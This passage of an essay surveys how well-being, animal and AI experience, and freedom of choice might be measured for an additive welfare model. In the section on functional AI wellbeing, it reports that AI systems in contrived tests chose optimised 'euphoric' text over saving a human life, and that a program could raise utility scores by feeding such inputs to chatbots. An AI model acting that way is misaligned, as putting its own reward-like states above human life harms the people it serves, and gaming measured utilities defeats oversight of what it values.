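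This requires people to have a lot of insight into their own answers, so the researchers also asked about something they could verify. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height. The resulting score was about 0.14, but this supports the main result only if people use the scale the same way for height and satisfaction.

Kaiser and Lepinteur reran 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. If the answers on a well-being scale can be spaced in any way, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. If the spacing is only as uneven as people typically report, the figure falls to about 25%, and almost none of the papers' main statistically significant results can change sign. Some findings hold under any spacing. For example, in American survey data, the estimated effect of unemployment on well-being is always negative, because being unemployed makes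 people more likely to fall below every cut-off on the scale.

Relabelling the answers is less drastic than what Bond and Lang did to groups A and B, since they also changed the spacing within each answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the spacing within answers made little difference in practice, because a continuous scale gave nearly the same results as one with separate numbers. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) use response times to learn how people are spread out within each answer, since someone close to the boundary between "pretty happy" and "very happy" tends to take longer to choose.

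All this makes it fairly safe to say that unemployment is bad for people, but much less safe to say how bad, which is what the additive model needs. With evenly spaced numbers, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate that an American on the median income would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. Plausible changes in the spacing give figures from $186,000 to $312,000. A model that trades E against B and C would have errors of a similar kind in every trade.

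### Correcting for different habits

Even if everyone spaces the numbers evenly, one person's 7 may be another's 8. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for this by asking 3,358 online workers questions that should have the same answer for everybody, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. They found that two numbers describe a person's habits quite well: how far their answers sit above or below other people's, and how much of the scale they use.

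Suppose most people rate two circles at 50 and 70, and Priya rates them at 65 and 75. Each of her ratings is half the usual rating plus 40. If she rates her life satisfaction at 70, the equivalent rating on the usual scale is (70 − 40)/0.5 = 60.

The correction hardly changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of their links with anxiety. It mattered most for inequality. Allowing for random error as well as differences in how people use the scale reduced the variance in well-being by more than half. Much of the apparent gap between happy and unhappy people may therefore come from how they answer surveys.

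The method works better for groups than for individuals. With a realistic number of calibration questions, one person's corrected score is biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate averages and variances instead. A program could not rely on the sum above to find Priya's E. About two-fifths of the differences in scale use were specific to particular kinds of question, and calibration questions about circles cannot correct for those. Questions that describe imaginary people's lives might, but Priya may feel more sympathy for those people than another person does, or fill in the missing details differently.

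### Calculating feelings from other data

It would be convenient to skip the questions and work out how people feel from what happens to them. The neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues published an equation for this in 2014. They had 18,420 people play a game on their phones in which each of 30 rounds offered a choice between a sure reward and a gamble. Every two or three rounds, the players rated how happy they were at that moment. The equation predicts the rating after round t:

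Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

The sums run over all rounds j up to t. CR is the sure reward, if the player took it. If the player gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average payoff and RPE is how far the result was above or below that average. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count less.

A gamble with equal chances of £10 and nothing has an EV of 5. With made-up weights of 0.4 for w₂ and 0.6 for w₃, winning changes happiness by 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 points. Losing changes it by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the loser feels worse than before despite having lost no money. If γ is 0.5, the winner's 5 points shrink to 2.5 by the next round.

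*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) reports that the equation accounts for 47% of the variation in the typical player's ratings. That is respectable for such a short formula, but adding up the rewards accounts for 46%. The game also involves small wins and losses over a few minutes, which are very different from grief or a happy marriage.

Daswani and Leike wanted a definition that would also work for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. They define its happiness at each step as

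r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V is its earlier estimate of all the rewards to come, and V′ is its new estimate. This γ discounts future rewards instead of past ones. For example, Mary gets a free drink on a flight just as she hears that the engines have failed. If the drink is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and her estimate of the future drops from 100 to 20, her happiness is 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 100 = −81.

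Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness did slightly worse than the others on Rutledge's data, at 41%, a result they call inconclusive. It also implies that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however good or bad that world is. An agent that receives a reward of −10 at every step, and fully expects it, scores the same as one that always receives and expects +10. Daswani and Leike can reply that they equate reward with pleasure and treat happiness as something separate. But E is supposed to include pain, even when the person expects it.

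The definition also doesn't allow comparisons between agents. If all of an agent's rewards are multiplied by ten, it will behave exactly as before once it has adjusted, but its happiness score will be ten times as large. One agent could use its own estimates to work out how happy it would be in another's place, but Daswani and Leike note that two agents doing this might each conclude that the other was happier.

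Brain scans seem to offer a more direct measure. In 2013 the neuroscientist Tor Wager and colleagues applied heat to volunteers' arms, scanned their brains, and trained a program to predict their pain ratings from the scans. The resulting pattern of brain activity, called the neurologic pain signature, distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than 90% of the time. It also weakened when volunteers received an opioid painkiller.

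But the program learned to recognize pain from people who said how much it hurt. Kaiser and Oswald point out that nobody can conclude that happiness is visible in some part of the brain without first assuming that reported happiness means something. The happiness equations also depend on people's reports. Rutledge's team chose the weights to fit the players' ratings, and Daswani and Leike need such ratings to show that their quantity should be called "happiness".

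Methods calibrated against people's own reports can still be useful. Early thermometers also had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, and people now trust a thermometer over a feverish patient who feels cold. Doctors could similarly use a pain scan to detect a false report or to assess a patient who can't speak. But the scan can't by itself show that the step from 2 to 3 on a pain scale is the same size as the step from 8 to 9, because the program that interprets it learned its numbers from people using that scale.

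## Estimating experience in animals and machines

Surveys, phone prompts and pain scans all depend on people saying how they feel. A hen can't say how she feels. A chatbot will give a rating if asked, but it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so the rating may not describe any real feeling. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence to score either of them for E.

They need to estimate how likely the being is to be sentient, which means having experiences that feel good or bad, and how intense those experiences can be. The usual measure of intensity is the welfare range, the distance between the best and worst welfare a being can have at a time, with the human range set at 1. If p is the probability of sentience and R is the range the being has if it is sentient, then

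Expected welfare range = p × R

A being's expected welfare range is the probability that it is sentient multiplied by the range it would have if it were, assuming that a being that feels nothing has no welfare. If a fish is 60% likely to be sentient and would then have a fifth of a person's range, its expected range is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of a person's. An injury that lowers the fish's welfare by half its range then counts as a loss of 0.06.

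Very different cases can have the same product. A being that is certainly sentient but has a hundredth of our range scores 0.01, and so does a being that has our full range but only a 1% chance of feeling anything. Hurting the first certainly does a little harm, while hurting the second almost certainly does none but might be as bad as hurting a person. The additive model would treat the two alike, but a cautious person might treat them differently.

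### Welfare ranges for farmed animals

The best-known estimates come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In 2023 it published welfare ranges for eleven farmed species to compare the benefits of helping farmed animals with those of helping people. The team assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain count towards welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them. On these assumptions, a chicken's pain matters less than a person's only if it is less intense.

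There is no agreed way to measure how intense another animal's feelings are, so the team looked for proxies. It started with theories about what pleasure and pain evolved to do. These feelings may represent things as good or bad in a way that motivates an animal to act, let it compare unlike options such as eating and resting, or help it learn. On all of these theories, animals with richer concepts, more complex decisions or more varied emotions might have a wider range of feeling.

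The researchers listed over 100 traits relevant to those abilities, such as reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward and do something else instead. They searched the scientific literature for each species and recorded whether it probably has or probably lacks each trait, or "unknown" if they found no relevant studies.

The simplest way to turn such a list into a number is to let every trait raise the range by the same amount. The team built several models and dropped some, including one that gave all species equal ranges, because critics could say it favoured animals. It combined the rest in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. If an animal is 70% likely to have a trait, the trait counts as present in about 70% of the runs. The output is a spread of possible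 ranges.

The team then adjusted for the possibility that some animals fit more experience into a second than people do. One possible sign of this is how fast a light can flicker before it looks steady to the animal. Jason Schukraft had earlier estimated about a 70% chance that species differ in this way and that the difference matters morally, and about a 40% chance that flicker data roughly track the difference, so the team gave the flicker data only partial weight. Finally, it adjusted each range for the probability that the species is sentient.

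| Species | Median | Interval from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
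| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The upper bound of the chicken interval is more than 400 times the lower bound. Some upper bounds exceed 1, partly because the flicker data suggest that some animals experience things faster than we do. The researchers found it implausible that bees would have a wider range than salmon, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to change it and because the two intervals overlap so much.

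The median of 0.332 for chickens compares how intense a chicken's and a person's feelings can be at one moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because the capacity for welfare over a whole life also depends on how long that life is. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has 0.5 × 10/80 = 0.0625 of the capacity for welfare of a person who lives for 80. The human "best" used in the comparison is the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably well short of the greatest pleasure a person can feel.

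Rethink Priorities illustrates the use of these ranges with cage reform. It assumes, for simplicity, that a chicken's range is 10% of a person's, so if human welfare runs from −50 to 50, chicken welfare runs from −5 to 5. If a hen's welfare is −2.5 in a conventional cage (half the worst possible) and −1.25 in a cage-free barn (a quarter of the worst possible), the reform gains 1.25 points per hen per year. A DALY, one lost year of healthy human life, corresponds to 50 points, so the reform averts 1.25/50 = 0.025 DALYs per hen per year. Keeping 40 hens in barns instead of cages for a year would therefore equal one healthy year for a person.

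With the published median of 0.332 instead of 10%, about 12 hens would be enough. The bottom of the interval would require 2,000 hens, and the top fewer than five. The answer also depends on where zero falls within the welfare range. If chicken welfare ran from −9 to 1, the range would still be 10 points wide, but the same reform would avert 0.045 DALYs, because more of the range would be suffering.

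### Criticism of the ranges

In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (June 2026), James Brobin argues that people who use the project's estimates trust them too much. Brobin objects mainly to the simple additive model, which uses 48 behavioural proxies and accounts for most of the estimates. A species may score low because it lacks the proxies or because biologists never looked for them. The model also treats traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social, though bonobos probably have far more complicated social lives. Some proxies might not affect the intensity of experience at all. Anxiety gives an animal one more way to feel bad, but if it displaces other emotions, the animal's worst moment may be no worse.

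Brobin also questions whether the proxies should be added up. Suppose an animal has 24 of the 48 proxies and a human has all of them. If each proxy adds the same amount, the animal's range is half the human's. If each proxy makes feelings 10% more intense, the animal's range is 1/1.1²⁴ of the human's, or about 0.1. Nothing in the literature on shrimp or chickens shows which rule is right.

Bob Fischer, who worked on the project, acknowledged all these limitations in his reply and said that "low confidence is the right orientation." He pointed out that correcting for missing research would raise the estimates for fish and flies, while grading the traits would lower some estimates. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense alongside a more general argument that, if hedonism is true, species probably don't differ very much, so anyone who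 proposes a difference should have to justify it.

This reply explains a lot about the medians. The team assumes that animals are similar to humans except where it finds evidence of a difference, so a species that biologists have studied well and found clever will score close to humans. Someone who starts by assuming that a chicken's feelings are faint, and asks for evidence that they are strong, could read the same studies and get a much lower number. Fischer would say we should have low confidence in that number too.

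Vasco Grilo, commenting on Brobin's post, found that the ranges in Fischer's later book are roughly proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 0.188. Under that rule, an animal with a thousandth of our neurons has about 27% of our range. With an exponent of 1 it would have 0.1%, and with an exponent of 2 it would have a millionth. Grilo considers any exponent from 0 to 2 reasonable. But Brobin thinks neuron counts are a poor guide to feeling, since many neurons may do unrelated work, such as arithmetic.

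### The Digital Consciousness Model

For machines, most of the effort has gone into estimating p. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a system is to have any subjective experience. Subjective experience is broader than sentience, because a being might see colours without ever feeling good or bad.

Researchers disagree about what consciousness depends on, so the model includes 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, in which consciousness depends on a central store of information that the system broadcasts to its specialised parts. Others are informal, such as the view that something is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Under each stance, some of 20 general features, such as attention or intelligence, count as evidence for consciousness. Evidence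 for the features comes from 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon compounds or doing well on visual puzzles.

Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator. A computer repeatedly draws a set of indicators from those estimates and uses Bayes' rule to work out what each stance implies about whether the system is conscious. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the system is conscious divided by its probability if the system is not. The team gave every system a starting probability of 1/6, or odds of 0.2. For language models from 2024, the overall likelihood ratio was about 0.43, so the odds fell to 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.086, a probability of about 0.08.

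| System | Median, all stances weighted equally | Medians for single stances |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 0.006 | up to 0.03 |

Chickens scored higher than language models on 11 of the 13 stances. The exceptions were the person-like stance and one based on cognitive complexity. Language models did worst, and chickens did well, on stances that emphasise biology or controlling a body. Weighting the stances by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found them hardly changed the totals.

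The model gives humans only an 85% chance of being conscious, partly because it leaves out our best evidence, which is that we can tell from the inside. It estimates how likely an unfamiliar species is to be conscious, given only its indicators. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability, and raising that from 1/6 to 1/2 increases the estimate for humans to 95%. Shiller and colleagues chose 1/6 partly because it spreads the results out enough to compare them, and they say it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They are more willing to defend the order of the four systems and whether the evidence raised or lowered each one's probability.

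Even those comparisons rest on few people. Sixteen experts answered questions about language models, but only six of them covered every indicator, and just two experts answered questions about chickens. The team itself supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA. The model also assumes that indicators with the same parent feature are independent of each other, given whether that feature is present, so it can double-count abilities that tend to occur together.

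*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that sorts theories by the level at which consciousness is supposed to arise: behaviour, computation, causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. The probability that current language models are conscious runs from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how someone divides their confidence among these levels and reads the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures show how sensitive the result is to its assumptions and are not an established range. More data about the machines would not settle a disagreement over whether consciousness requires a living body.

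Nobody has a comparable estimate of R for machines, so a p of 0.08 can't be turned into a score for E. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024), Derek Shiller, who worked on both of Rethink Priorities' projects, advised against simply extending the animal method to non-biological systems. Behaviour that suggests feeling in an animal with a brain like ours may be much weaker evidence of it in a program trained on human text.

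### Functional wellbeing

Another approach is to ask whether a system behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad, without deciding whether it feels anything. Ren, Li and colleagues' *AI Wellbeing* (2026), which shares its title with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper, calls this functional wellbeing and measures it in 56 AI models.

The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the method in detail in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). The researchers collected transcripts of many kinds of conversation, from clerical tasks to attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. They put two transcripts into a language model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and required it to answer A or B when asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad".

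After many such choices, they fitted a utility to each experience, using a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each experience gets a mean μ, for how much the system values it, and a standard deviation σ, for how much that value varies. In the standard version, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means are 1.2 and 0.2 and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the fraction is 1/1 = 1, and the system should choose A about 84% of the time. The fit was reasonably good for a wide range of systems, and it improved as they became more capable. A system that answered at random would not have produced such consistent choices.

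Choices between experiences show which is better but not whether either is good, so Ren and colleagues used a further technique to find a zero point between good and bad. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30, creative or intellectual work +1.32 and coding +0.70. Tedious tasks scored −0.33, violent threats from the user −1.33, a conversation with a user in crisis −1.34 and attempts to get round the system's safety rules −1.63.

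The researchers also asked the systems to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the utilities was 0.47, so one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The correlation was higher in more capable systems. This could be because both measure something real, or because larger systems are better at giving consistent answers about a character.

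Some of the evidence goes beyond answers to questions. In twelve systems whose internal activity could be inspected, a simple program used that activity to predict the systems' choices with 82.9% accuracy, nearly as well as the utilities themselves, at 84.6%. Systems that were given a way to end conversations tended to use it more in those with low utilities, though the link was much stronger in some systems than in others.

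Williams accepts that these studies have found internal states that respond to events in a regular way, but such states need not have valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. A system might prefer one conversation to another as a chess program prefers one move to another. It might end a conversation because it judges a request inappropriate, then describe itself as sad when asked. Or it might be playing a part. The question about which experience made it happier assumes that it can be happy, and may prompt it to answer as a character who can.

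Research at Anthropic, which Williams also discusses, makes the role-play explanation harder to dismiss. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns of activity in a Claude model that correspond to emotions such as fear and joy and affect what it writes. But the model uses the same patterns for its own side of a conversation, for the user and for characters in stories, as we would expect if the patterns represent information about somebody's emotions. A novelist also keeps track of a character's grief without feeling it, though people probably use some of the same brain machinery for their own emotions and other people's.

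Several tests could help separate these explanations. One is whether language models try to change their own states, as a person with a headache may take a painkiller to relieve the pain without treating its cause. None of the main studies checked this. Another test comes from animal research, where scientists train an animal to approach one signal for a reward and avoid another that brings a punishment, then show it a signal in between. Animals in a bad state tend to respond to this signal as if it predicted punishment. If a supposed bad state in a language model also made its unrelated judgements more pessimistic, the state would look less like a script about sadness.

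Williams concludes only that nobody has yet shown that language models have such states, not that they lack them. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of measuring these states and proposes three tests for when researchers may say that a system has a functional welfare state. It is mainly about predicting risky behaviour, and whether the system feels anything may not matter for that purpose, though it matters a great deal for estimating E.

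Even if all these states were felt, the utilities would not supply the missing R. As with a learning agent's rewards, multiplying the whole scale by ten would change no choices, so a score of +2.30 could stand for mild contentment or for bliss. Maximising the utilities would also be risky. Ren and colleagues designed inputs called "euphorics" to score as high as possible, and some are images that look like noise to people. A program that maximised these scores could raise its total by showing such images to chatbots. In contrived tests, systems chose a euphoric piece of text over saving a human life.

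### The two-envelope problem

Even with good estimates of p and R for every being, we would have to choose whose welfare to use as the unit, and this choice can change the answer.

The problem takes its name from a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as the other, and you pick one at random. If yours holds X, the other seems equally likely to hold 2X or X/2, which averages 1.25X, so it seems you should switch. But the same argument would then apply to switching back.

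Brian Tomasik described a moral version in *two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. In his example, as Shiller presents it, we can help either one human or two elephants. One theory says that elephants matter as much as humans. The other says that value is proportional to neurons, and we assume that an elephant has a quarter as many as a human. If the theories are equally likely, the calculation goes like this:

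| | Theory 1: equal value | Theory 2: value by neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elephants, in human units | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| One human, in units of two elephants | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The elephants are worth more than the human when measured in human units, but less when measured in elephant units. Both calculations are correct. They give different answers because the average of a set of ratios is not the inverse of the average of their inverses.

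The gap between the two methods grows with the uncertainty. Suppose a chicken's range is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.001 of a person's. In human units, a chicken averages about 0.25. In chicken units, a person is worth either 2 or 1,000 chickens, which averages 501, so a chicken is worth about 0.002 of a person. The two results differ by a factor of about 125. If there is any chance that chickens feel nothing, the average in chicken units becomes infinite or undefined. The formula p × R avoids this only because it uses human units.

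Michael St. Jules defends using human units in *Welfare and moral weights*, a series of essays. We know suffering from our own experience, which is why we think it matters. Learning that the human brain has fewer neurons than we thought would not make a migraine hurt less. We don't know how much suffering goes on in a chicken, so the chicken's side of the ratio is the uncertain one. St. Jules compares this with discovering that ice is water, which shows that there is more water in the world but does not change the value of a glass of water. Using human units tends to raise the priority of animals, as it did in the chicken example.

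Shiller gives a similar defence of Rethink Priorities' method, which sets human welfare at 1 under every theory. Tomasik thinks the problem has no solution when the uncertainty is about morality, because rival moral theories have no common unit. Shiller replies that the project assumes one moral theory, hedonism, and that the only uncertainty is about which facts indicate strong feelings. This reply works if there is a fact about how much a chicken suffers, but the problem returns if deciding what to call suffering is partly a moral judgement, as Tomasik and Carl Shulman have suggested.

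Readers of Shiller's post objected with a story about aliens. A human and an alien meet in space, each with a friend drifting away, and they can save only one friend. Suppose value depends on neurons, and the human thinks the alien's friend has a 25% chance of having a tenth as many as a person, a 50% chance of having the same number and a 25% chance of having ten times as many. The expected number is 0.025 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.025 times a person's, so the human should save the alien's friend. The alien reasons the same way and concludes that it should save the human's friend. The commenter titotal thinks this is plainly wrong, and that they should save whoever is closer.

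Shiller answered that the two have different evidence, since each knows only its own experience from the inside. Lukas Finnveden replied with a case in which someone temporarily loses all memory of what feelings are like. Before the memories return, this person has no reason to favour either side, and so would accept a penny to help humans instead of aliens. Afterwards, calculating in human units favours helping the aliens, so the person pays two pennies to switch back, for a predictable overall loss of one penny.

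Shiller's best response is that the story assumes something odd about probabilities. Suppose human and alien feelings could each have a strength of 1 or 2, and we know that they differ. If you discover that yours have a strength of 2, you know that the alien's are weaker. The alien can't be equally likely to feel half or twice as much as you whatever you discover, unless you expected aliens to have stronger feelings from the start or began with probabilities that cause other problems. This response removes the predictable loss, but it means that, besides human units, we need a prior view of how strong human feelings are compared with those of other possible minds. Shiller admits to being uncomfortable with that idea.

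St. Jules also considers what happens when we are unsure which standard of welfare to apply. One standard might require only unpleasant feelings, while another might require the ability to think about one's own mental states. A being then has a list of scores, or vector, with one entry for each standard:

w = (w₁, w₂, w₃, …)

A being that doesn't meet a standard gets a zero for that entry in the list. We could reduce the list to one number by multiplying each entry by a coefficient and adding the results, which is another weighted sum.

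The coefficients have to cover both how likely a standard is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. Say we are 80% confident in a standard that chickens and humans meet equally well, and 20% confident in a second standard that only humans meet. If both carry the same stakes, a human scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and a chicken scores 0.8. If the second carries 1,000 times the stakes, a human scores 0.8 + 200 = 200.8, and the chicken's 0.8 is 0.4% of that. If it carries a thousandth of the stakes, the chicken gets over 99.9% of the human score. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how much chickens matter from being 80% confident that they meet the right standard. Even a small chance that chickens also meet the second standard would help set a minimum. With a 1% chance, the chicken's score when the second standard carries 1,000 times the stakes would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4% of the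 human score.

Human units don't solve this, because humans meet many standards and we would have to choose one as the unit. St. Jules prefers methods that need no common scale, such as a moral parliament, in which each theory gets votes in proportion to our confidence in it. We could use one to decide whether to fund cage reform or a hospital, but it wouldn't produce the value of E for a hen that the additive model requires.

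## Measuring capacity for choice

C looks easier to score than E, because an observer can often see what someone is able to do without knowing how anything feels to them. The blogger's version of C accounts for penalties for choosing, but economists usually start with a simpler measure, how much freedom a given set of options gives a person.

### Counting options

The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a score that would fit easily into the additive model. The score is the number of actions on a list that a person is free to do, divided by the total number on the list. Someone who is free to do six out of ten gets 0.6, or a C of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

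Counting sounds crude, but Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible assumptions lead straight to it. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, gives them in this form:

1. Any two sets with a single option give equal freedom, because neither gives any choice.
2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
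3. Adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them gives more freedom.

If the ranking is also transitive (when A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, A ranks at least as high as C), a set with more options always ranks as giving more freedom, and sets of equal size rank equally.

The proof can be illustrated with two cafés, and it works whatever their dishes are like. One serves soup and salad, the other curry and pizza. By the first assumption, soup alone gives as much freedom as curry alone. If salad is added to both, soup and salad give as much freedom as curry and salad. Salad alone also gives as much freedom as pizza alone, so if curry is added to both, curry and salad give as much as curry and pizza. The two cafés therefore offer equal freedom. If the first café adds dal, it offers more freedom than the second, because soup and dal give more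 freedom than soup alone, and this stays true when salad is added to both.

The theorem gives only a ranking. It doesn't show that going from one option to two adds as much freedom as going from 50 to 51, so it can't provide the interval scale that the additive model requires.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting options "naive". *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) retells their example of a person who can already travel by blue car and is then offered a red car. If freedom is measured by counting options, the red car adds as much freedom as a train would. Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options. If goods can be bought in any quantity, a shopper with £20 can divide the money in infinitely many ways, and so can a shopper with £200.

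The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to the first assumption. Suppose you want to walk home from the office. In one case you may only walk normally, and in the other you may only hop on one leg. You have one option in each case, but Sen thought it absurd to call you equally free. The second assumption has a similar problem, because permission to hop hardly adds to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

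The reason an option is missing also seems to matter. In the survey's example, a man who can't become a footballer seems to have lost more freedom if the state bans black people from playing than if he has a physical disability, though the same career is missing from his list. A simple count of options also ignores penalties. A journalist who will go to prison for publishing a story is still able to publish it, so the count includes that option at full value. The blogger's definition would give her a lower score, which seems right, but it has no unit for how bad prison is.

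### Options worth having

An obvious fix is to count only options that somebody might want. Jones and Sugden suggested this nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in the same position would prefer it to everything else available. In their account, adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

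These rules contradict the first assumption. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Being able to do both gives more freedom than being able only to hop, because walking is significant. Being able only to hop gives the same freedom as being able only to walk, because neither offers a choice. Being able only to walk gives the same freedom as being able to do both, because hopping is insignificant. It follows that being able to do both gives more freedom than being able to do both. Sen would resolve the contradiction by dropping the first assumption.

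Sen's own alternative is the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. He compared a person who fasts with one who starves. Both may be equally hungry and malnourished, but the person fasting could eat. The approach values capabilities that people have reason to value, so being able to eat counts for a great deal and a choice between two brands of soap powder for very little. This fits our judgments better than counting options does, but somebody has to decide which capabilities to include and how much each is worth. Capabilities also depend partly on the body. If C included Jill the dancer's ability to dance, stiff joints would lower it, and there would be even less reason to score B separately.

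Basteck and Lojkine propose a more modest fix, which is to treat two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference that person could have. The red and blue cars then count as one outcome for someone who couldn't care about colour, but as two for someone who might have cared, even slightly.

The economist David Kreps explained the value of options by uncertainty about one's own future tastes. Suppose Maya must book a restaurant today for Friday. There is a 50% chance that she will want fish, in which case fish will be worth 10 to her and steak 4. Otherwise fish will be worth 2 and steak 8. A restaurant that serves only fish has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and a steakhouse also gets 6. One that serves both gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, because she can decide when she arrives. In general, the value of a set A is

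V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where p(s) is the probability of having tastes s, and the maximum is the value of the best option x in A for someone with those tastes. A second, identical fish dish adds nothing, and neither does a dish she will never want.

Counting options is a special case. If every ranking of ten dishes is equally likely to be Maya's, and she cares only about getting her favourite, a restaurant that serves four of them has a 40% chance of serving her favourite, and each further dish adds 10 percentage points. Counting therefore makes sense when we know nothing about a person's tastes, but we usually know something.

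Kreps proved that a ranking of sets has this form if it never places a set below one of its subsets and meets one further technical condition. This is of limited help to a programmer because the conditions are so weak that many different probabilities and utilities, and even other kinds of formula, produce the same ranking. Someone would still have to estimate Maya's tastes. If her options matter only because they help her get what she will later enjoy, C is a forecast of E, and the model counts the same benefit twice.

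### Empowerment

A different measure comes from research on artificial agents. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the amount of information an agent's actions can carry about the state of the world afterwards. An observer who sees only what happened tries to work out what the agent did. The more an agent's actions determine what happens, the easier this is. As Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, write it for a single decision,

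Empowerment = max I(a; s′)

Here a is the action and s′ is the resulting state. I is their mutual information, which is how much learning the action reduces our uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over how often the agent takes each action.

If four buttons each open a different door, the agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four open the same door, or if a random door opens no matter which button the agent presses, the agent has none. Partial control gives an intermediate amount. If two buttons each open the right door 90% of the time and the wrong one otherwise, the agent has about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for reliable buttons.

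This measure improves on counting because it ignores actions that change nothing, gives less credit for unreliable ones, and needs no list of valued capabilities. But it gives an agent as much credit for trivial effects as for important ones. A prisoner with ten light switches can produce 1,024 patterns of light, which is 10 bits. Being able to unlock the door and leave would add one bit. Heitzig and Potham object that the measure isn't clearly connected to people's ability to attain goals and doesn't account for human error.

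### Heitzig and Potham's measure

Heitzig and Potham start with goals instead. A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want, such as any state in which she has a job in Berlin. For each possible goal, a program uses a model of the world and of human behaviour to estimate the probability q that she would attain it if she tried. It then squares the probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

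Power = log₂(q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …)

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of two goals she picks has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone with eight possible goals and a 50% chance of attaining whichever she picks also has 1 bit, because log₂(8 × 0.5²) = 1. Without the squaring, the second person would have 2 bits. Squaring favors a few reliable options over many risky ones. The full version also discounts goals that take longer to attain.

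Because the probabilities allow for mistakes, extra options can reduce a person's power. Heitzig and Potham model someone who usually picks the option she wants but slips more often as the menu grows. The figures below follow from their formula for one assumed level of reliability:

| Number of options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
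| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

At this level of reliability, about 19 options are best. A program that maximised empowerment in the older sense would keep adding them.

Most of the formula follows from axioms, as Pattanaik and Xu's did:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Only the attainment probabilities matter, whichever goals they belong to. Raising any of them raises power, goals that are equally attainable in both situations don't affect a comparison, and adding an impossible goal changes nothing. | Transform each probability in the same way and add up the results |
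| Making a likelier goal more likely, at the equal expense of a less likely one, raises power. | The transformation must curve upwards |
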